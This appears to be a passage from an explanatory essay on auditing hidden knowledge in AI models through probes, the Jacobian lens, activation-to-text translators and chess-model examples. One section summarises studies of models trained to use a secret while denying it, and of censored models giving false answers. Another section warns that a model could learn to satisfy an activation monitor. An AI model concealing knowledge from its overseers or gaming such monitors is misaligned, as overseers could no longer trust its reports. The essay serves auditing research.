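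Another useful comparison is with a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a language model's activations predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model's activations do. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematical reasoning. If activations from any competent chess model predict players' ratings equally well, the result may mostly reflect the chess games themselves, though this wouldn't rule out that the audited model knows the ratings.

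Subtracting a baseline can itself hide knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes only those parts of speech that the word itself doesn't settle. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe on this representation would score worse than a probe on the words alone, and the subtraction would come out negative. Their *conditional probing* gives one probe the baseline B together with the representation R, gives another only the baseline, and takes the difference:

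Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The score then measures what the representation adds, without a penalty for what it lacks. With this method, part-of-speech information in the language model RoBERTa was found to remain usable in much deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. For the chess model, B could be the blunder count, and the method would test whether the activations reveal anything about the players beyond that count.

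### Answers that a model can rank but not produce

Language models let an auditor compare probes with questions, because she can ask for a fact directly and also look for it inside. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of hidden knowledge on this comparison. They take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a scoring method that rates each answer. The model's knowledge under that method is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

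K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs).

A value of 1 means perfect knowledge. An *external* scoring method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an *internal* one may also use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model judge which were correct, and added the true answer if it had not come up. They used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came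 from a linear probe trained on separate questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the true answer a probability below 1%.

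One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never generated "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. Generation probability ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model to verify each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

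The definition compares the probe with every possible external method. Nobody can test them all, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three, so the 40% is the gap between one probe and the best of three ways of reading the probabilities. A scorer could also favor the correct answers in the Volvo example without any information about buses, because both answers repeat a word from the question.

### How much of the gap needs a look inside

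In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the model's own output scores for YES and NO reached 0.89 on the same scale, because the model tended to favour YES more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The knowledge therefore seems not to have been deeply hidden, and changing one number, the threshold between the two answers, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

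In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues also found that in the usual setting, where a model writes its own answers, ten surface features of the answer text matched or beat probes on the activations. Some of the 40% in *Inside-Out* could therefore come from surface features or from external scores that nobody tried. These findings don't refute the paper, though, because it compared answers to the same question and included probabilities among its baselines.

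The gap can also come from asking in the wrong way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can complete it in roughly its original context, and as *known* only if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. The best models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking (producing intermediate text before the answer). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but didn't directly know. The models also did worse on reversed questions, much like Jack, who could get from his neighbour's name to her apartment but not back. They could often still pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test.

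*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that thinking brought out correct answers that were effectively unreachable without it, even over many attempts. Writing out its thinking gives the model more computation and can bring up related facts that lead to the answer. An auditor who reports that a model couldn't answer should therefore say how much text the model was allowed to write first.

Hints extend the search, but a hint may give the answer away. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model finish it. As a control, it supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand.

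### Everything computable from the probabilities

*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) defines a model's *implicit knowledge* much more broadly, as every answer that an algorithm could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to text. The model's *explicit knowledge* is what it answers correctly, with reasonably high probability, when asked. This definition of "implicit" depends on what a process can recover, not on how the model stores it, so in audit terms it is a claim about access.

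Without a limit on computation, the definition is far too broad. Hongler and Emil accept that a model able to recognise legal chess moves has perfect play in its implicit knowledge, even if it plays terribly, because an algorithm could use the model to search the whole tree of possible games. In *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) add the condition that the algorithm must finish within a fixed amount of computation. This excludes perfect play but still allows operations that need little computation, such as comparing a statement's probability after "the following is true" with its probability after "the following is false".

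An auditor who samples answers needs about 1/p samples to see an answer of probability p once. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in 10,000, 1,000 samples have roughly a 90% chance of missing it, while an auditor who can read the model's probabilities can get that figure with one calculation. Some of the answers that never appeared in *Inside-Out* may have been missing for this reason, although low probability doesn't explain why the probe ranked them first.

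An auditor can examine a model's probabilities even if the model can't answer questions. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compared the probabilities that a Classical Chinese language model gave to real and invented events. Over training, the measure of factual knowledge rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the model's use of expressions of uncertainty showed no upward trend. The tracking set had only three items, so these numbers are weak evidence, but the same method can be used with a chess model. An auditor can show it the same position after a beginner's game and after a master's, and compare the probabilities it gives to every legal move, including moves it would almost never play.

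### Unwilling and unable

A model can also fail to report a fact because it was trained not to. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of models that use a fact but deny knowing it. The first gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction that it won't disclose. The third gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

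Cywiński and colleagues first confirmed that the models used their secrets. For example, they gave the gender models questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The models did far better than their untuned originals and about as well as an original that had the secret in its prompt. The benchmark therefore has a known right answer, which most audits lack.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. *Black-box* methods gave it only the audited model's input and output text, while *white-box* methods also gave it readings of the activations. On direct questions about the secret, the auditor using the best black-box methods was right more than 90% of the time for the instruction and gender families. White-box methods also helped, but less. Almost no method worked on direct questions to the secret-word models, which Cywiński and colleagues attribute to how strongly training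 had suppressed the word.

White-box methods did less well because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. On ordinary requests, where the models were using their secrets, readings of the activations improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same readings from the untuned models did not help, except in the instruction family, where the untuned model could already partly decode the instructions. Auditors should therefore read activations while the model is doing a task that requires the secret. *Activation Oracles* (2025) later used the same secret-keeping models to test a method that translates activations into words.

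These secrets were trained in by brief fine-tuning, and real ones might be harder to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training of two of the families, which made white-box methods look unrealistically good on the secret-word models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied concealment they had not created. They asked Chinese language models 90 questions on politically sensitive subjects. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, which is good evidence that they had the knowledge. The models could also classify their own answers as true or false quite accurately. Several methods increased the number of true answers, but none removed all the false ones.

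The terms "unwilling" and "unable" assume nothing here about what a model wants. A model is unwilling to report a fact if it can produce the report but its training suppresses it. It is unable if it could not report the fact even without that suppression. To tell the two apart, the auditor changes the circumstances in which the question is asked without adding information about the answer. If the model then reports the fact, it was able to. If it doesn't, it may be unable, or the suppression may have persisted despite the change, as it did with the secret word.

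A chess model that learned only to predict moves is unable in this sense, and it has had no training in concealment, so persuasion would not help. The case would be different if a developer penalised the model for adapting to its opponent's strength, because that training might suppress the behaviour but leave the information in place.

### How to word a negative result

Villuri and colleagues report a careful negative result. They described a series of moves on a grid to a model and asked whether a stated end point was correct. The wrong end points were the true end points of other paths, so the end point alone could not reveal the answer, and a probe given only the end point scored exactly 0.500. On long paths, the model's output scores reached 0.54 and the probe on its activations 0.58, both close to chance. They concluded that no further verdict was linearly decodable at any layer. On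 short paths, which the model could partly follow, the same probe reached 0.70, so the method could detect a signal.

A negative audit result needs at least the following four parts. The entries for the chess model are invented.

| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The exact fact, and the inputs on which the auditor looked for it | Whether White is a beginner, after move 20 of games between club players |
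| Reader | The kind of probe or question, and where it reads | Logistic regression and a two-layer network with 50 hidden units, on each of 20 layers |
| Data | The number of labelled examples, and how the auditor divided them | 50,000 games for training and 10,000 for testing, with no player in both |
| Budget | The computation, the number of attempts and any limit on the search | 200 training runs and 100 hours on one processor |

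The auditor also has to name her baselines and say how large an effect she could have missed. No finite test can show that usable information is exactly zero, but it can put an upper limit on it. To show that the search works, she can fine-tune a copy of the model until it demonstrably uses the fact, and then run the same search on the copy. Her report might read:

> We tested whether probes could predict, after move 20 of games between club players, if White was a beginner. We trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network with 50 hidden units on 50,000 games and applied each to 20 layers. Neither probe did better than the same probe on an untrained twin of the model, and the 95% upper limit on the advantage was 0.01 bits. The search took 200 training runs and 100 hours on one processor. The same search found the information in a copy of the model that we had trained to use it.

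## Checking whether the knowledge can be put into words

A probe can find a fact in a model's activations without showing whether the model could state that fact. Asking a question takes far less work than using a probe, so if a model could report all the information it used, an auditor could do most of her work by asking. If it can't, she needs to find out why, because some possible reasons have nothing to do with what the model knows.

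### Three reasons for saying nothing

The simplest reason is that the model has no language output, as with the chess and X-ray models.

A model may also lack a word for the content. Chess players have names for forks and pins, but a chess model might group positions in a way that no player has named. Giving the model a language output wouldn't help much until someone coined a term or found a good enough description. Language models can have a milder form of this problem, because they build text from a fixed list of tokens and many ideas have no token of their own.

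The remaining possibility is that the model can produce suitable words, but the content does not reach the part that produces reports. This resembles Drayson's example of speakers who can't recite the grammar of their own language. The secret-keeping models in the previous section differ because training suppressed reports they could otherwise have made.

The auditor's next step depends on why the model can't put the knowledge into words. If the model has no language, she needs another reporting process, such as its moves. If the content has no name, she can try to convey it with examples. If the content doesn't reach the model's reports, she has to look inside the model to find out what the reports draw on. Language models are the best models for studying this last case because they have words for almost everything and may still fail to use them.

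### A lens for what a model is poised to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied whether a model's knowledge can be put into words, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method for finding content that a model can report is relevant here, rather than the theory of consciousness that the title refers to.

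At each token of a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. The lists in the middle layers are not yet in a form that W_U can reliably turn into scores. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to them anyway, which works fairly well near the end of the model and less well in earlier layers.

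The *Jacobian lens* first measures how a middle layer influences the last one. Let h_ℓ,t be the list at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the list after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. If we nudge one number in the first list, the numbers in the second list shift slightly. The Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, is the table of all these slopes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

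J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts.

To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output ranks the whole vocabulary, and the top few tokens serve as a rough description of the activation.

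Averaging over many prompts is essential because the slopes from a single prompt mix the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. The average leaves mostly the general tendency, so the top tokens are words the model is ready to say if the occasion arises, not necessarily the next word. For example, when Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, the word "spider" appears in the lens readings from the middle layers, even though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

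The lens gives each token a direction in the space of activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions may reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights. They call the set of activations that such mixtures can produce the *J-space*. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

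### Which part of a concept reaches speech

To test whether reports really draw on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. They then swapped the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations. If the columns of a matrix V are the two directions, the amounts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, a standard tool for reading off amounts when the directions aren't at right angles. The new activation is

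h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If an activation had 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby", it would now have 0.5 and 3, with everything outside those two directions unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this with editing a scoreboard, which would not change the game.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on output tokens, so changing those directions should change the output. The result also doesn't show whether other parts of the activations could drive the report equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activations just before Claude answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.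 They then split the vector into its J-space part and the remainder.

The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it put the target among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the lens's own directions. Swapping along the rest of the vector did so on only 5% of trials. Even that effect seems to have passed through the J-space, because it disappeared when the experimenters held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values.

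The researchers had rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the rescaling enlarged it considerably. The percentages therefore compare the effects of equally large changes, not how much each part contributes when nobody intervenes.

The same method worked on reasoning that the model never put into words. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts with an unspoken middle step, swapping the J-space part of that step redirected the answer on 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the J-space amounts were held fixed, swapping the remainder redirected the answer on 6% of trials. This is better evidence than the sports example because the model was not about to say the swapped word.

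### The same fact under different questions

If a model's reports draw only on the J-space part of a concept, it might use a fact for one purpose without being able to report it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For one Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read the question. When asked to name the language, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

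The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all of these tasks. The model depended on that content to name the language and to answer questions about it, but not to continue the passage.

The next experiment used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue a passage in the same layout, a model has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, yet the lens showed essentially no numbers in the J-space. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there. For one passage it answered 46, and after a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties, it answered 65. The same swap did not change where it broke lines.

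In another version, Claude had to give only the first letter of the count. It answered F before the swap and S after it. Numbers appeared in the J-space even more often than when Claude had to state the count, although Claude never wrote a number.

| Task | Is the fact in the J-space? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
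| Continue the passage in its language | Yes | Hardly |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Hardly |
| State the line length | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the line length | Yes, most often | Yes |
| Break lines at the right width | Almost never | No |

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the line-length result as information passing from an automatic to an accessible regime on demand. For an auditor, this means that whether knowledge can be put into words can depend on the question. Claude can state the line length when asked, but while it is breaking lines, the length affects its output without being in the form that its reports use. An access table like the one Elga and Rayo made for Jack and his neighbour would need a separate row for each task.

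The question can change the lens readings even when the text stays the same. In another test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When Claude was asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the lens readings. When it was asked what part of speech came next, such words appeared at three places in the passage.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found a similar dependence in models that answer questions about images. Their version of the lens could read different concepts from the same picture when the question changed. Concepts became easier to read early in the training that connected images to words, but the models began reliably selecting the concept relevant to the question only later.

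These experiments also show a limit of the earlier advice to read a model's activations while it does a task that requires the hidden fact. That worked for the secret-keeping models, but an auditor who applied the Jacobian lens while Claude was breaking lines would have found no number. She should also run the lens while asking the model about the fact directly. During the task itself, she would do better with a trained probe, which can detect information outside the J-space.

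Eight and eleven passages are small samples, and the results come from one company's models. The lens may also miss some numbers that the model could report. In a separate experiment, swaps of small number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the lens doesn't pick out.

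### How far to trust the lens

The most obvious limit of the lens is that it can name only concepts that have their own token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of the token "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism (the response of living things to day length) or something quite different.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, try to address this by using the tokens from the lens as clues. If the lens shows "black", the model proposes phrases that start with that word, such as "black hole", and the method checks how well each phrase matches the original activation. They tested it on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. The concept was among the top ten readings for 36.6% of the sentences, averaged over five models. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the rate rose to at least 80%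 in every model. The main difficulty therefore seems to be proposing the right phrase rather than recognising it, and the same difficulty applies to concepts that nobody has named.

The lens is also only an approximation. Let f be the function that takes an activation to the average of the later final-layer lists. The best straight-line approximation to f has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

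*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains when the lens matches W*. Integration by parts shows that the average Jacobian equals −E[f(h)s(h)ᵀ], where s is the gradient of the logarithm of the activations' probability density. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the average Jacobian is exactly W*. One error arises because real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, and another because f is curved, so even the best linear approximation misses part of it. In the model tested, both errors were larger in layers further from the end.

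A lens built from average slopes can miss a variable's effect when the function is curved. Suppose f(h) = h² and h is equally likely to be positive or negative by the same amount. The slope, 2h, averages to zero, so the lens would show no effect even though h completely determines the output. The lens could miss a concept for the same reason if the concept makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half.

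In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens can't read them, so an auditor learns very little from finding no relevant words there.

Independent replications have had mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. He and two junior colleagues reproduced what he considers the core claims on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. However, swaps affected verbal reports only weakly, and the experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, which he thought could be because they had made mistakes or because the model was less capable. In questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping the final answer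 worked better than swapping the middle step, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to produce many false positives, so he recommends it for generating hypotheses more than for confirming them. The lesson about questions is based mostly on the experiments with Spanish passages and line lengths, which he does not list as replicated.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a more negative result. On two old models with at most 355 million parameters, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of one and 22 of 23 layers of the other. The author, a self-described beginner, mainly tested how well the lenses matched the models' next-token predictions, but the Jacobian lens is meant to find words that a model might produce later. It also did worse at predicting the following few tokens, which is closer to its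 purpose. However, the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The result is a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens works on every model, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

The vocabulary problem is much worse for a domain-restricted model. If an auditor built the same lens for a chess network, W_U would give scores to moves instead of words. She could learn which moves an activation disposes the model to make, but the word "beginner" could not appear in the list.

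### Knowing that a problem has no answer

Researchers don't need the Jacobian lens to look for a gap between knowing and saying, even in language models. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used ordinary linear probes to study how models handle maths problems that have no solution. One problem asks how many licence plates start with two different letters, then adds that the letters must be the same. A small Llama model ignored the contradiction and answered 1170, although a probe on its activations classified the problem as unsolvable.

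The study used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. The researchers trained two probes for each of seven models. The *knowledge* probe predicted whether the problem was solvable. The *verbalization* probe predicted whether the model's written answer treated the problem as solvable, as judged by another language model. The knowledge probes scored between 0.655 and 0.872, where 0.5 is chance, and the verbalization probes scored between 0.831 and 0.937.

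The two probes used different directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.255 and 0.647 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent the two things separately. The results are compatible with that, but the overlap is considerable, given that two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity near zero. Two imperfect probes for a single fact could also have somewhat different directions.

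They then added a warning to the ordinary prompt that the problem might be unsolvable, or that it very probably was. This changed the verbalization probe's verdict but not the knowledge probe's in 18.9–55.2% of cases, depending on the model and the warning. The reverse happened in 6.6–17.6%. Xiros and colleagues take this to mean that the warnings mostly changed the models' statements rather than their knowledge.

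The way they trained the probes weakens this conclusion. They pooled activations from all the prompts, and a problem's true solvability is the same whatever the prompt says, so training favored a knowledge probe whose output didn't change with the warnings. The verbalization labels did change with the warnings, so the verbalization probe's output had to change too. One would therefore expect the rates to differ somewhat even if the models had only one representation of solvability.

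Interventions provide a more direct test. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, pushing the activations along the combined direction made the model say more often that an unsolvable problem had no solution. Without restrictions, the push also made the model reject many problems it could have solved, so Xiros and colleagues applied it only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem. In the Gemma and Llama models, the same kind of push changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on the answers. The model that answered the licence-plate problem was one of these. Its activations contained evidence of the contradiction, but nobody has shown that it used the direction the probe found.

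### Translating activations into sentences

An auditor may want more than a list of tokens or a score for one fact. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an activation in ordinary sentences. They consist of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

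activation h → text → reconstructed activation ĥ.

Reinforcement learning trains the two models together and rewards them when ĥ is close to the original activation h, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text shows that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it reaches that word.

The verbalizer, not the audited model, writes these sentences, and they can be false. The verbalizer is rewarded for how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the whole text, so a description can score highly even if one of its details is wrong. The verbalizer's own knowledge of language may also influence what it writes. Gong and colleagues mention a finding that, in a related method, familiar word associations overrode the information in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues likewise warn that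 free-text methods risk confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the activations.

The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions also depend on the layer, and that even repeated themes need independent confirmation before they count as audit findings. One way to confirm a theme is to edit a description, turn it back into an activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, which worked in some of Anthropic's examples. The post also warns against rewarding a model for activations that translate into harmless text, because the model might learn to satisfy the translator.

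Any language model used to translate a chess model's activations into words has been trained on a lot of writing about chess players, so it might describe "a nervous beginner" just because the phrase is common in that writing. As a control, the auditor could give the translator activations from an untrained copy of the chess model. If it still described nervous beginners, she would know that the phrase came from the translator. If it described them only for the trained model, and only in games that beginners had played, she would have evidence that the activations contain information about playing strength. That information would be decodable, but this would not mean that the chess model could put it into words.

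### Teaching a concept without words

Some content can pass from a model to people without any description. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and has no language output, so what it learned need not match any idea that players have named.

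They looked for concepts as directions in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the positions that would follow AlphaZero's preferred move with those that would follow a worse one. They then searched for a direction along which the first set consistently scored higher, using as few activations as possible.

Many such directions could be accidental or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped that version find the right moves in other positions of the same kind. They also checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction better than activations from human games. If so, the concept was probably new to people.

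In the final test, four top grandmasters each tried to solve positions that illustrated the selected concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any verbal explanation of the ideas behind them, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

Four players are too few to estimate the improvement precisely, and some of it may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The filters also removed any concept that the earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples, so the study can't show that every concept a model can't put into words can be taught this way. The study still makes it hard to argue that knowledge is out of reach just because a model can't describe it.

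An auditor could adapt this method to look for knowledge about people. Suppose a chess model trained on human games has a direction that she can't name. She could collect the positions that score highest along it, show some of them to experienced coaches, and ask them to sort new positions into high-scoring and low-scoring. If the coaches succeed, they have learned to recognise something the model registers, even if they can't say what it is. She could then check whether the high-scoring positions come mostly from beginners' games. She would still need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the direction.

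### What an auditor can conclude from silence

The more likely a model would be to state the knowledge if it had it, the more strongly its silence suggests that it doesn't. A chess model is always silent, whether or not it has the knowledge, so its silence isn't evidence either way.

A language model's failure to state a fact when asked can be some evidence that it lacks the fact. Suppose a model that has a certain kind of fact fails to state it 30% of the time, and a model without the fact fails 95% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the fact is absent by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The auditor can estimate the 30% by asking about facts that interventions have already shown the model to use. These need to be facts of the same kind, since a model that readily names capital cities may be much worse at reporting what it represents about its users. If the auditor asks again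 in similar words and the model fails again, she can't simply multiply by 3.2 a second time, because both failures may have the same cause.

A correct answer is stronger evidence if the question didn't give it away and the model is unlikely to have guessed. It shows that the model can report the content when asked that question. The content may not have been available for report beforehand, because the question may have brought it into the J-space or led the model to work it out for the first time. To test whether the same content also affects the model's ordinary behaviour, the auditor needs to change it inside the model and see whether both the answer and the behaviour change. In the Spanish example only the answer changed, so Claude's report that the language was French was a poor guide to how it would continue the passage.

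She should therefore report what she asked, what the model was doing at the time, and what words or other outputs it had available. For the chess model, she can simply write that it has no language output.

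## Testing for knowledge without awareness in people

Someone who uses a fact without mentioning it may be unaware of it, or may never have been asked the right question. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years trying to tell these cases apart. Their subjects can talk, rate their own confidence and follow instructions, so psychologists work under much better conditions than someone auditing a chess model. Even so, they still disagree about whether anyone has clearly shown that people learn without awareness.

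### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

The most studied method comes from the psychologist Arthur Reber, who introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967. He used an *artificial grammar*, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. It works like a map of one-way paths with a letter on each path, and any route from the entrance to an exit spells a grammatical string. Later researchers often used a grammar with the letters M, R, T, V and X, which produces strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT but not MVRTR.

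Reber's subjects memorised 20 strings without knowing that the strings followed rules. He then told them there were rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they could not state the rules. Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect. Dienes and Perner put the typical score at about 65% in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*.

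Reber concluded that people had absorbed the structure of the grammar unconsciously. For this to be true, they must have learned the grammar's rules and been unaware of them. If they didn't learn the rules, their failure to state them isn't evidence that their knowledge was unconscious, because they couldn't have stated rules they hadn't learned.

### Letter pairs instead of rules

In *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (1990), Perruchet and Pacteau proposed that people learn which pairs of letters occur in the strings and reject new strings that contain unfamiliar pairs. In their first experiment, some students studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes. Others studied only the pairs that made up those strings, such as XV and TT, so they could not learn the full grammar.

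All the students then judged the same test strings. Some strings broke the rules only in their first letter. Perruchet and Pacteau excluded these because students who had studied only pairs could not have known which letters could start a string. On the remaining strings, the students who had studied whole strings were right 59.3% of the time and those who had studied pairs were right 61.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

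In the second experiment, everyone in the main groups studied whole strings. Half of the ungrammatical test strings contained a forbidden pair, and the other half contained only permitted pairs, with one in the wrong place. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings students rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings they rejected, so guessing gives zero. Students scored 19.6 on strings with a forbidden pair and 7.0 on strings with a misplaced pair. The lower score was still reliably better than that of students who had studied random strings, so people seem to have learned a little more than a list of pairs.

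The third experiment tested whether people were aware of the pairs. Another 58 students studied the strings and then rated each of the 25 possible pairs from 1 (sure it had not appeared) to 6 (sure it had). Pairs from the strings averaged 4.4 and new pairs 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then calculated how each student would have done on the grammar test by rejecting every string that contained a pair the student did not recognise. The simulated score was 18.9, close to the 17.2 that students in the first experiment scored.

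The simulated and real scores came from different students, and Perruchet and Pacteau adjusted the cut-off for "recognised" when a student would otherwise have rejected too few strings. The match therefore shows that knowing pairs would be enough to produce the usual scores, but not that each student relied on this knowledge. This is still a serious problem for Reber's conclusion, because the usual test can't distinguish someone who has absorbed the grammar from someone who remembers some pairs.

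### Patients who cannot remember the strings

People with amnesia can help separate the two accounts because brain damage has left them with very poor memory for recent events. Knowlton and Squire (1996) used artificial grammars to test whether such classification depends on implicit knowledge. Their amnesic patients classified new strings about as well as healthy people but barely recognised the letter pairs. If classification depended on consciously recognising pairs, the patients should have classified the strings much less accurately.

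Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, had already argued that most evidence from amnesia does not bear on awareness in this sense. They distinguish forgetting an event from being unaware of what one learned from it. For example, a patient who hears a tone several times, each time followed by an electric shock, may forget that this happened and still know that the tone means a shock is coming.

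A patient with amnesia who has studied letter strings might fail a recognition test and still be aware that the pair XV looks right. The test asks whether a pair appeared earlier, and amnesia makes that kind of question difficult. The patients' results are therefore good evidence that people can classify strings without normal recognition memory, but weaker evidence that the patients had no awareness of the knowledge they were using.

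### Four conditions for a test of awareness

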